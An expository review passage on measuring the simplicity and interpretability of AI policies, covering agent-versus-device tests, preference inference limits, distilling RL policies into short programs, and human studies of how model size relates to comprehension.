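"It is trying to win" is a very short description of a Go program. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) developed a test for when such a description is better than a mechanical one. They call a system a device if we describe directly how it responds to each input, and an agent if we describe it by a goal it pursues.

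Their method calculates how probable the observed actions are under each kind of description. Let M_d be the average probability that all possible devices give to the actions, and M_g the average over all possible goals, with more weight on simpler devices or goals if the user wishes. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

As in MDL, we can convert each probability into bits by taking its −log₂, and the description with fewer bits is better. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. For the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the mechanical description is a huge list of weights, but describing the goal takes only a few words.

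Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on what is in front of it and the direction of its last move. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves for each, so specifying a device exactly takes 48 bits. Specifying one of the four balloons as a goal takes only 2 bits. The table gives the scores for five paths, converted to bits.

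| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The straight path makes an agent more than 900 times as likely as a device. The inefficient path also favours an agent, since a simple device would be unlikely to reach that balloon. The agent description scores 44 on the path with two targets only if the agent's goal can change. With one fixed goal, it scores 133, and the device becomes the better description. Random moves take at least 2 bits each, so neither description compresses them.

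The agent's score includes the bits for the goal but not the planning needed to reach it. Someone who knows only that the system's goal is to reach the magenta balloon still has to find the shortest path through the walls. This is easy on a small grid, but to predict AlphaGo's next move from its goal, a reader would have to play Go as well as AlphaGo does. Orseau and colleagues recognise that if the device's score includes computing time but the agent's score leaves out planning, almost everything can look like an agent. They suggest doubling the number of bits counted for the goal to compensate.

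A program that plans towards a goal is also a mechanical description. If computing time isn't counted, describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it by its goal, enough to write down the planning method. Perfect Go play would then be simple under either description. But a trained network doesn't play perfectly, and "it is trying to win" leaves out its characteristic mistakes. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by adding bits whenever an action isn't the best one available. Nobody can calculate this total for AlphaGo, because nobody knows the best move in most positions.

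Knowing an AI's goal can still be useful to someone who can't predict any of its moves. A beginner who knows that AlphaGo is trying to win and is good at Go can confidently predict that it will win, while knowing almost nothing about how the game will unfold.

### Why simplicity can't identify the goal

Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually chooses the best action for its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether we can work out the goal without such an assumption. They split a policy f into a reward function R, which scores how desirable each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits if

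p(R) = f.

Every reward function fits every policy, because we can always choose a planner that ignores its reward function and produces that policy. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that we know what the policy does in every situation. They also prove that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't solve the problem.

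Consider the system that goes straight to the magenta balloon. The sensible description is that it wants the balloon and plans well. Three other pairs fit equally well:

- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the goal.
- It wants to make exactly the move it makes in each situation, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It wants to avoid making exactly those moves, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

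Each of these pairs just restates the policy. They are also simple, because a short program can take the shortest pair that fits, apply its planner to its reward function to obtain the policy f, and then build any of the three pairs from f. Each therefore takes at most c bits more than the shortest pair, where c is the length of that program. As in the invariance theorem, c depends on the language, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is small in any ordinary language.

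Simplicity also can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and change the planner to reverse the signs back before planning, the new pair describes a system that wants to stay away from the balloon and is as bad as possible at doing so. This pair produces the same moves, and its description is only a few instructions longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the three that restate the policy. To separate a person's goals from their mistakes, we would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or wine. People disagree about what is rational, and the same person's answer can change with the order of the questions. The proof doesn't depend on this conjecture.

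Any of these pairs can be used to predict the policy, since they all give the same actions. The choice between them matters when predicting what a better planner would do with the same goal. Improved planning will make the system reach the balloon more reliably if its goal is to reach the balloon, but turn round if its goal is to avoid it.

The proof considers only behaviour, so evidence from inside a network might rule out some pairs. For example, if the network calculates the distance to the balloon and compares several routes, it isn't just looking up a stored move for each position. But such evidence may not show whether an internal number is a reward that the network maximises or a penalty that it minimises, because the calculation would be identical apart from the label. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about which goals and mistakes are reasonable, and that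 we can't learn these from observation alone.

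## Policies rewritten as small programs

Researchers can test whether a policy has a short description by trying to write one. In policy distillation, they train a small program, often a decision tree, to copy the actions of a large network. They then run the program on the task by itself and compare its score with the network's. A high score shows that a short policy can do the task, but not that the network has a short description.

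### Copying an expert

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. Researchers run the network, which they call the expert, record the action it takes in each situation, and fit a program to the record. But small errors soon lead the program into situations that aren't in the record. If a network always drives near the middle of the track, the record has no examples of how to get back from the edge.

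An algorithm called DAgger fills this gap:

1. Run the expert and record the situations it meets and its actions.
2. Fit a small program to the record.
3. Run the program and note the situations it reaches.
4. Find out what the expert would do in each of them, add the answers to the record and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the researchers usually keep the program that scores best. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used a similar procedure to write programs that drive a simulated racing car. The expert was a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Without step 4, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish a lap.

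### Programs for driving and Pong

The car has 29 sensors, but the program that Verma and colleagues print for its acceleration uses only two, engine speed and position across the track. It sets a target engine speed g of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. If r is the current engine speed and r′ is the previous reading, then

acceleration = 3.97(g − r) + 0.01S + 48.79(r′ − r),

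where S is the sum of the last five differences between the target and the actual speed. The car accelerates when its engine is below the target speed and eases off if engine speed is already rising quickly.

On the easier of two tracks, a lap took 62 seconds with the programs and 54 with the network. On the harder track, it took 159 seconds with the programs and 110 with the network. The programs could contain "if" statements, as the one above does. Without them, laps were only 0.04 seconds slower on the easier track but 6 seconds slower on the harder one, so the length they add was worthwhile only on the harder track.

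In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) copied neural networks into decision trees so that software could check the trees for safety. A tree's size is its number of nodes, counting both questions and final actions, so a tree with three nodes has one question and two final actions.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
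|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Policies written as trees aren't always short. The half-cheetah tree has 4,878 questions and still scores 4 percent less than the network.

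### Trees that compare two numbers

Each question in the Pong tree compares a single number, such as the height of the ball, with a threshold. This suits Pong poorly, because it matters whether the paddle is above or below the ball. On a graph of paddle height against ball height, the boundary between the two cases is a diagonal line, which the tree can only approximate with a staircase.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, whose programs can also test the difference between two numbers. As with parity, this small addition to the language made a long description much shorter. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat their experts on six of eight Atari games, while trees limited to single-number tests never came close to the experts in the same experiments.

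INTERPRETER still failed on Tennis and on two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d, but its programs were short enough to edit by hand. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the expert ignored the divers it was supposed to rescue, because the game gave no points for bringing them to the surface. After the researchers added one line that made the submarine go up when it had a diver, the program rescued at least one diver in 98.5 percent of games, up from 18.6 percent. That edit didn't require understanding the rest of the program, so it is only weak evidence that people could follow the whole policy.

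### Measuring 40,000 small policies

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of program on 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They copied expert policies into linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and tiny neural networks. The trees had between 4 and 128 nodes. Counting each size separately, they had 15 kinds of policy, and they produced about 40,000 policies by repeated fitting.

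The researchers used two proxies for simulatability, based on Lipton's distinction between the work needed for one prediction and the size of the whole model. They measured the work as the time a computer takes to choose one action, and the size as the program's length in bytes. To make these measurements comparable across policies, they first "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, writing out each calculation without loops or operations on whole lists of numbers. Without this step, policies of the same kind had almost the same measurements even when one had many more parameters than another.

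One unfolded program is for a car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley and must rock back and forth to gain speed. From the car's position p and velocity v, the program gives each action a score:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The program then takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, where p is about −0.5, "push left" scores highest if v is below about −0.009, and "push right" scores highest at almost every other velocity the car can reach. There, "push the way the car is already moving" describes the policy almost completely and needs no arithmetic. The program's size in bytes is therefore only a loose upper limit on the length of the policy's shortest description.

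The two proxy measures, running time and size in bytes, often ranked policies differently. Trees ran faster than neural networks because choosing an action requires following only one path through the tree. But a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues therefore plotted score against each measure separately.

The best kind of policy also depended on the task. A small neural network best balanced score and simplicity for landing a spacecraft, while a tree did so for Pong. Simpler policies didn't always score lower, and only those that were simple enough solved Pong. This may be because a small program is less able to fit accidental details of the expert's play. None of the small policies reached the required score on Seaquest.

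To find out which tasks have simple policies, the researchers trained a model to predict the two measures from features of each task. The number of inputs accounted for 81 percent of the feature importance in predicting time and 36 percent in predicting size. Some of this follows from the method, since a linear formula with 180 inputs has far more terms than one with four. The percentages are also rough because there were only 16 tasks.

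The results agree with some earlier findings about which models people find easier, but Kohler and colleagues did not test the policies on people.

### Programs that language models write

By 2026, researchers were also asking language models to write policies directly, without an expert network to copy. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had a model write a Python program for a game, watch how it played and revise it. One early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and often arrived late. The revised program aimed for

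predicted height = current height + 5 × change in height per step,

and held still only when the paddle was within 4 pixels of that height, instead of 8. Its score rose from −8 to +18. The model needed seven attempts and about 25,000 steps of play to find it. PPO, a standard way of training neural policies, did better on Pong, Breakout and Freeway after 20 million steps, but the written programs beat it on three other Atari games.

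In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had ten language models write programs for 27 control tasks, including several walking robots. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model's programs averaged 0.728, compared with 0.204 for the simple programs it started from and 0.656 for neural policies trained with PPO. PPO had one training run of at most a million steps per task, so its score may understate what neural policies can do. The program search rewarded high scores, not brevity.

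In this method, a language model writes a program for each task using information it already has about the task, and the finished program runs without the model. Despite the method's name, it doesn't copy a network's actions. A program that plays Pong is a short description of one skill, but it doesn't make the language model that wrote it any easier to explain.

The programs that language models write for games seem to consist mostly of familiar parts. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) classified the code of 84 winning programs from a competition between game-playing agents. These programs relied mainly on "if" rules and on formulas that score each possible action so that the program can pick the highest-scoring one.

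### Leaving out perception

Most of these programs don't take screen images as input. The program that drives Verma and colleagues' car receives sensor readings. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for Pong receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, although its expert worked from images. INTERPRETER reads the positions of objects from the game's memory, and Ahmed and colleagues' programs start from a list of objects.

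The length of such a program is an upper bound on the conditional complexity K(f | z), where z is whatever turns the screen into a list of objects. The program is useful to someone who already trusts the list and wants to know how the policy chooses its moves. But a full explanation of a policy that works from images must also cover how it recognises a ball, and this part may be much longer.

The list of objects also determines what a short program can do. In Ms Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the maze walls as background, but a program needs them to navigate. In Seaquest, a program can't manage the submarine's oxygen if the list leaves out the oxygen bar.

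Perception can be simple when images are predictable. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a 153-line program that plays a tile-merging game from screenshots. The program identifies the tiles by sampling colours at fixed points, then simulates the possible moves. These points and colours are specific to one version of the game's graphics, so this isn't evidence that an equally short program could recognise a pedestrian in a photograph.

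### Equal scores with different behaviour

Verma and colleagues' racing programs show how much a program can differ from the network it copies. The search compared each program's actions with the network's, but continued only while the reward improved. On the easier track, the program's steering actions had less than a quarter of the spread of the network's. On four new tracks, the programs finished every time and the networks always crashed, so anyone who used the programs to predict the networks would have been badly wrong.

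Conversely, a program can copy almost every action yet fail at the task, so counting matching actions can rank a useless policy above a good one. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example that works like a corridor. The expert walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a large prize. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert at every step except the turn, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees at almost every step, but reaches a prize nearly as large at the other end.

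Tests on ordinary games can also miss differences. The 31-node tree played toy Pong perfectly in tests, but verification software found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, a mistake the original network didn't make. In Atari Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 99.9 percent, and one INTERPRETER program used the opponent's height in one of its conditions. Replacing it with the ball's height made no difference in normal games, but kept the program from failing when the researchers made the opponent stand still after each shot.

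A high reward may not mean that a policy performs the intended task. Ahmed and colleagues' program for a humanoid robot scored 473 on a walking task by keeping the robot upright, but the robot typically ended up 0.44 metres behind where it started.

A program that matches all of a policy's actions may still not be mechanistically faithful, because it may choose them in a different way. The INTERPRETER study included a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. Kohler and colleagues extracted a program that reproduced every action, but it used checks that are not in the original rule, such as whether nitrogen minus biomass was below −930.64.

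### When the search fails

A failed distillation may only mean that the search was weak. Bastani and colleagues obtained very different tree sizes for Pong by changing only how they trained the trees. Ordinary DAgger treats every mistake alike. Their method, VIPER, gives each situation s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the score the expert can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the score it can expect if it takes action a first. The weight is small when the ball is far away, since any move is harmless, and large just before the ball reaches the paddle.

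| Pong score | Nodes with ordinary DAgger | Nodes with VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 31 |
| 20 | 3,459 | 127 |
| 21 | 7,967 | 769 |

Someone who had tried only DAgger would have overestimated the size of the tree needed for perfect Pong by a factor of ten. VIPER's column also shows part of an error-length curve, where gaining the last point of score takes 642 more nodes. But VIPER's advantage may depend on the setting. The INTERPRETER study found no difference between the two methods on Pong, possibly because its trees could compare two numbers.

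Tennis is a clearer case of a missed program. INTERPRETER's best 64-node tree did worse than a pair of 32-node trees, one for each side of the net, with a single test to choose between them. The better program is almost the same length, but the search, which picks each question without looking ahead to later ones, didn't find it. On Seaquest and two other games, fitting the trees to every available feature ran out of memory, so the researchers had to drop features that never changed.

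Searches by language models vary just as much. Zheng and colleagues' average score with the same model ranged from 0.466 to 0.722, depending on the software that ran the model and its tools. Choosing the best of five attempts at each task raised another average from 0.718 to 0.746. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) found that a coding agent did better when it proposed the outline of a program and an automatic search filled in the details.

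The best way to check whether a search can find a short program is to hide a policy known to have one. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) did this with 75 game-playing programs of 29 to 443 lines. Twelve language models watched each program play, could design opponents to test it, and tried to write a program that took the same actions. Starting from a basic program, they closed between 34 and 72 percent of the gap to the hidden program's behaviour. Better software and more reasoning cut one model's average error from 0.15 to 0.08, on a scale where 1 is the worst. Since a short program existed in every case, the shortfalls came from the search or from too little evidence.

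### Many equally accurate models

A general argument suggests that simple models often exist for data in tables, such as loan applications. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the Rashomon set as the models in a large family that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to this set. Under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simpler model, even if nobody has found one yet.

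A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the family contains 1,000 simple models, scattered through it as if at random, and the Rashomon ratio is 1 percent. The chance that no simple model is in the set is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the ratio is one in a million, the chance that at least one simple model is in the set is about 1 in 1,000. Both results depend on the assumption that simple models are scattered in this way. If the task requires complexity, they will all be inaccurate, however many there are.

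*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the ratio is often large in lending, healthcare and criminal justice. It shows that noisier data lead to larger ratios because of how people usually train models. For example, whether someone repays a loan may depend on a later illness or redundancy that no application form can record, so a complicated model has little advantage over a simple one.

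This is a good reason for the lender to try replacing its network with a short rule, but a much weaker reason to expect a short explanation of the network already in use. Repayments are noisy, whereas the network always gives the same answer to the same application.

### Tasks that favour short policies

Games and simulated robots usually have less noise than loan repayments, but many different policies can still do well if the task tolerates small errors. In Pong, for example, the paddle can hit the ball anywhere along its length. When Bastani and colleagues made the paddle in toy Pong slightly longer, the same 31-node tree passed the check it had failed with the original paddle. Short policies are easier to find when small errors are tolerated, and when the next observation arrives in time to correct a mistake.

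A policy is also easier to rewrite as a small program if the right action depends on a few quantities it can observe now. Ahmed and colleagues expect their method to suit such tasks, and think planning may be better where a policy must look far ahead. Their Flappy Bird programs often kept working when gravity or drag changed, sometimes after the researchers adjusted the numbers in the code. Adjusting the numbers was not enough when gravity pulled upwards, because the program needed a different structure. *DiPRL* (2026) similarly warns that a language with only "if" and "else" may produce a readable but inferior policy for long tasks that need loops or a record of past events.

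Short policies are harder to find for games with an opponent. In *AutoHarness* (2026), programs written by a small language model averaged 0.870 on 16 one-player text games. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, scored slightly lower, at 0.844, when it chose each move itself. Writing a complete policy for two-player games was much harder, because a program that looks ahead also needs a model of the game to search. Such a program might be short but impractical to follow, like a program that plays perfect chess.

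## Model size and operation counts compared with what people can follow

Kohler and colleagues measured the size in bytes and the running time of small policies, but did not test them on people. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested similar measures with people, using simpler rules and models. In their experiments, size often predicts how long people take, but it is much worse at predicting whether they find an explanation convincing or notice when a model is wrong.

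### The shortest formula for a category

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, asked why people find some categories easier to learn than others. Each feature of the categories studied has two possible values, so a formula using "and", "or" and "not" can define any of them. Feldman defined a category's Boolean complexity as the number of features in its shortest formula, counting repeats.

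For example, suppose amoebas are either large or small, and either shaded or unshaded. The formula "large and shaded, or large and unshaded" contains four feature words, but it means the same as "large", so its complexity is 1. The formula "large and shaded, or small and unshaded" has no shorter equivalent in this language, so its complexity is 4.

Participants had 10 to 20 seconds to study a screen of amoebas, sorted into members and non-members of an invented species. They then classified each amoeba from memory. In total, 215 people learned 41 kinds of category with three or four features.

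People made more mistakes on categories with higher Boolean complexity. Among categories with the same number of features and examples, complexity accounted for between 37 and 98 percent of the variation in accuracy. Across all the categories, complexity and labelling together accounted for about half. Labelling mattered because people did better when the species was the smaller group of amoebas than when it was the larger group. A category and its opposite have the same Boolean complexity, so complexity can't explain this difference.

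In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called this an important result for such categories but asked how far it extends to other kinds of learning. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) extended the result to regular and irregular categories defined by two measurements, and found that MDL gave a good account of how well people learned them. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe Feldman's original study as a high point of research that explains a concept's difficulty by the form of its rule. Many psychologists instead describe categories by their typical members, and Feldman left reconciling the two approaches to later research.

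Some of Feldman's formulas are also longer than necessary. Finding the shortest formula exactly is too hard in general, so he used shortcuts. This matters for six categories that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested in 1961. The objects vary in three features, a, b and c, and each category includes four of the eight possible objects.

| Rule for membership | Feldman's length | Length after further shortening | Difficulty for people |
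|---|---|---|---|
| a is absent | 1 | 1 | Easiest |
| a and b are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | Second easiest |
| If c is present, b is absent; if not, a is absent | 6 | 4 | Intermediate |
| At most one feature is present | 6 | 5 | Intermediate |
| a is present exactly when b and c both are | 6 | 6 | Intermediate |
| An even number of features are present | 10 | 10 | Hardest |

Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty exactly. But the rule in the third row can be shortened to "c and not b, or not a and not c", which picks out the same four objects with only four mentions of a feature. By that count, the rule is no more complex than the one in the second row, although people find it harder.

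The rule in the last row is parity, which has a very short description in Python and in English. If Feldman's language had a symbol for "one or the other but not both", a formula for parity would mention only three features, and parity would look simpler than some categories that people find easier. A language limited to "and", "or" and "not" therefore predicts this difficulty better than a richer one. This suggests that the choice of language would be less arbitrary if it were based on how well formula lengths match human performance. But the best language may depend on the task. These participants had to work out each rule from examples, whereas someone told "an even number" can apply the rule immediately.

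### Counting the operations behind one answer

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested 1,000 people, recruited online, who had complete models in front of them. They gave each person three models trained on invented data: a decision tree, a neural network with three hidden units, and a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

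For each model, participants first worked out its yes-or-no answer for one input. Worksheets for the regression and the network guided them through the arithmetic. They then gave the answer they expected after a small change to the input, without a blank worksheet. The table gives the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
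|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Guessing is right half the time, so these scores overstate how many people could do the task. If everyone who couldn't do it guessed, about 54 percent of people could run the tree, 27 percent the regression and 20 percent the network. After the change to the input, people's answers for the network were statistically no better than guesses.

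Slack and colleagues tested whether the number of operations a computer performs to run a model could predict these difficulties. They counted each comparison, arithmetic step and memory lookup. One tree, for example, needed 17 operations for an input that took five questions to reach an answer, and 32 for an input that took ten.

People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on a single network. They clearly made more mistakes on trees with more operations, but there was no clear trend in mistakes for the regressions or the networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that the range of operation counts may have been too narrow for these models, or that some participants never understood the task.

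Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. That number might be close to the limit of what people can do by hand, but Slack and colleagues didn't test trees or regressions of that size, so the difficulty could also come from something particular to networks.

### Whole trees and single paths

An operation count measures the work behind one answer, which may take only a few steps even in a large decision tree. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, measured the effects of a tree's size and of the path through it separately. They asked 69 researchers, staff and students, most of them with some training in data mining, up to 98 questions about trees that classify animals. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, the end points that give the tree's answers.

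The number of steps to the relevant leaf of the tree mattered most. When people classified an animal, a deeper leaf made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the question as harder in 16 of 18. The total number of leaves had a weaker effect, but it mattered more when people had to look through much of the tree to answer a question.

When people rated whole trees instead, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating across 11 trees, compared with 0.57 for the tree's depth. More than 90 percent of people found a tree with four leaves easier to understand than one with ten. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a whole model and the computation needed for one prediction.

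But the words in a tree mattered almost as much as its size. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred four leaves to ten by an average of 1.92, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by an average of 1.54. The trees with meaningful and meaningless names had exactly the same structure, so a count of leaves or operations would not distinguish between them. In Gauderis and colleagues' terms, changing the names changes the interpretation cost but not the representation cost.

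The reader's experience also made a difference. In the hardest task, people used a tree to find an unusual property of a kind of animal, such as being a bird that can't fly. Data-mining experts were right 89 percent of the time and students 64 percent. People classified animals correctly 98 percent of the time, far more often than Slack and colleagues' participants ran their trees correctly, but they had more relevant training and the subject was familiar.

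### New concepts take longer than extra lines

Some ways of lengthening an explanation slow readers more than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared three of them in lists of "if–then" rules by varying the length of the list and of its lines, the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. The rules were about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that people would not rely on what they already knew.

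A new concept is a combination of conditions that a reader has to treat as a unit. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, an alien counts as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. Later lines can refer to "windy" instead of repeating both conditions.

The table gives the average extra time that participants needed for a correct answer.

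| Change to the explanation | Extra time with medicines | Extra time with foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

The effect of new concepts was statistically clear for both foods and medicines. The effects of longer lists and longer lines passed the researchers' strict test for only one of the two, and the effect of repetition passed it for neither. Counting lines would give a definition the same weight as any other line, although a new concept took readers about as long as five or six ordinary lines.

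Even more surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. Naming a combination that appears often is a standard way to shorten a description, but Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

The result might be different for someone who uses the same explanation repeatedly. Each question in the experiment was about a different alien, so a participant who learned what "windy" meant had little chance to use it again. A loan officer who learns the lender's definition of "affordable" may use it hundreds of times. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary adds a lot to the length of an explanation of one token, but little per token when many tokens share it.

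None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder explanations mainly made people slower. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others failed practice questions. This probably excluded the people who would have made the most mistakes with complicated rules, so the results may understate how often such rules cause mistakes.

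People were less accurate when they had to decide whether changing one condition would affect the result than when they only had to predict the result. A refused applicant who asks "what if I earned more?" is asking the harder kind of question.

### Longer rules can seem more convincing

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

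A short explanation can still be hard to follow. The cartoonist Randall Munroe gives the example of driving directions that tell someone to take every left turn that doesn't lead to a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. These directions might be the shortest available, but few drivers could follow them.

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people pairs of rules learned from data about road deaths, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. Participants said which rule seemed more plausible, without having to check whether either was correct. Across five experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements. They showed no general preference for shorter rules and weakly preferred longer ones in two of the four topics.

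Two rules from the mushroom data suggest why. One classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul odour, and correctly identifies 2,160 mushrooms. The other identifies 2,192 using five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Fürnkranz and colleagues find the longer rule more convincing because it doesn't depend on a single sign. Similarly, a trunk is enough to distinguish an elephant from other animals, but a description that mentions only the trunk leaves out that elephants are also large, grey and heavy. A longer description can therefore be useful to someone who wants to know what the members of a group are like, even if a shorter one is enough to identify them.

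The preference may also come from the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed statement to be more probable than a general one that it implies. Someone who makes this mistake may believe a rule more because it has extra conditions, even if those conditions add no evidence. The researchers deliberately chose subjects on which participants couldn't reliably judge whether a rule was true, so the results are evidence about what people find persuasive, not about which rules help them understand a model.

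Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) studied preferences by asking students to compare pairs of models. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people find larger models more understandable, while Piltaver and colleagues say that it found the opposite. The study is therefore weak support for either view.

Size is still a common proxy for how comprehensible and plausible an explanation is. DFKI, a German AI research centre, says in its catalogue of measures for explanations that smaller ones are generally easier to understand and more plausible, and suggests file size in bytes as a measure that works for many kinds of explanation. The experiments with trees and rule lists partly support the claim about understanding, but Fürnkranz and colleagues' results count against the claim about plausibility.

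### Predicting a model without noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict what a model will do also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. The formula used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the numbers in the formula, while others saw only its inputs and its prediction.

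The two formulas gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one in the experiments, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the formulas. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then made their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed its predictions most accurately.

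People who could see the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. An explanation can therefore be completely accurate and only nine numbers long, including the formula's constant, yet make a model harder to predict. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in their second experiment.

Being able to predict the two-feature model didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the inputs and output of the eight-feature model. Most would have made better estimates by accepting the model's price.

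To test whether people could catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

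In a third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in a fourth experiment, with 800 participants, but largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. People's earlier guesses of the model's prediction may also have influenced their final estimates. Those who couldn't see the formula wrongly assumed it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price, which may have helped them reach a better estimate. But earlier guesses can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the formula still made people worse at correcting the model's prediction in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess it first.

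Someone can predict a model's output just by carrying out its steps, but to catch its mistakes they also need their own idea of what the right answer should be. For example, a loan officer who knows the lender's rule can correctly predict a rejection for someone who seems to earn £3,000 a year. But the officer also has to look at the application to notice that the applicant gave a monthly salary by mistake.

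People's opinions of a model don't always match either ability. In the first experiment, participants were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they didn't follow it more closely. This difference in confidence didn't appear in the second experiment. Lage and colleagues found a closer match between opinions and performance, since people generally rated explanations that took longer to use as harder. But the researchers point out that participants effectively earned more per hour by finishing faster, which may have made them dislike slow explanations.

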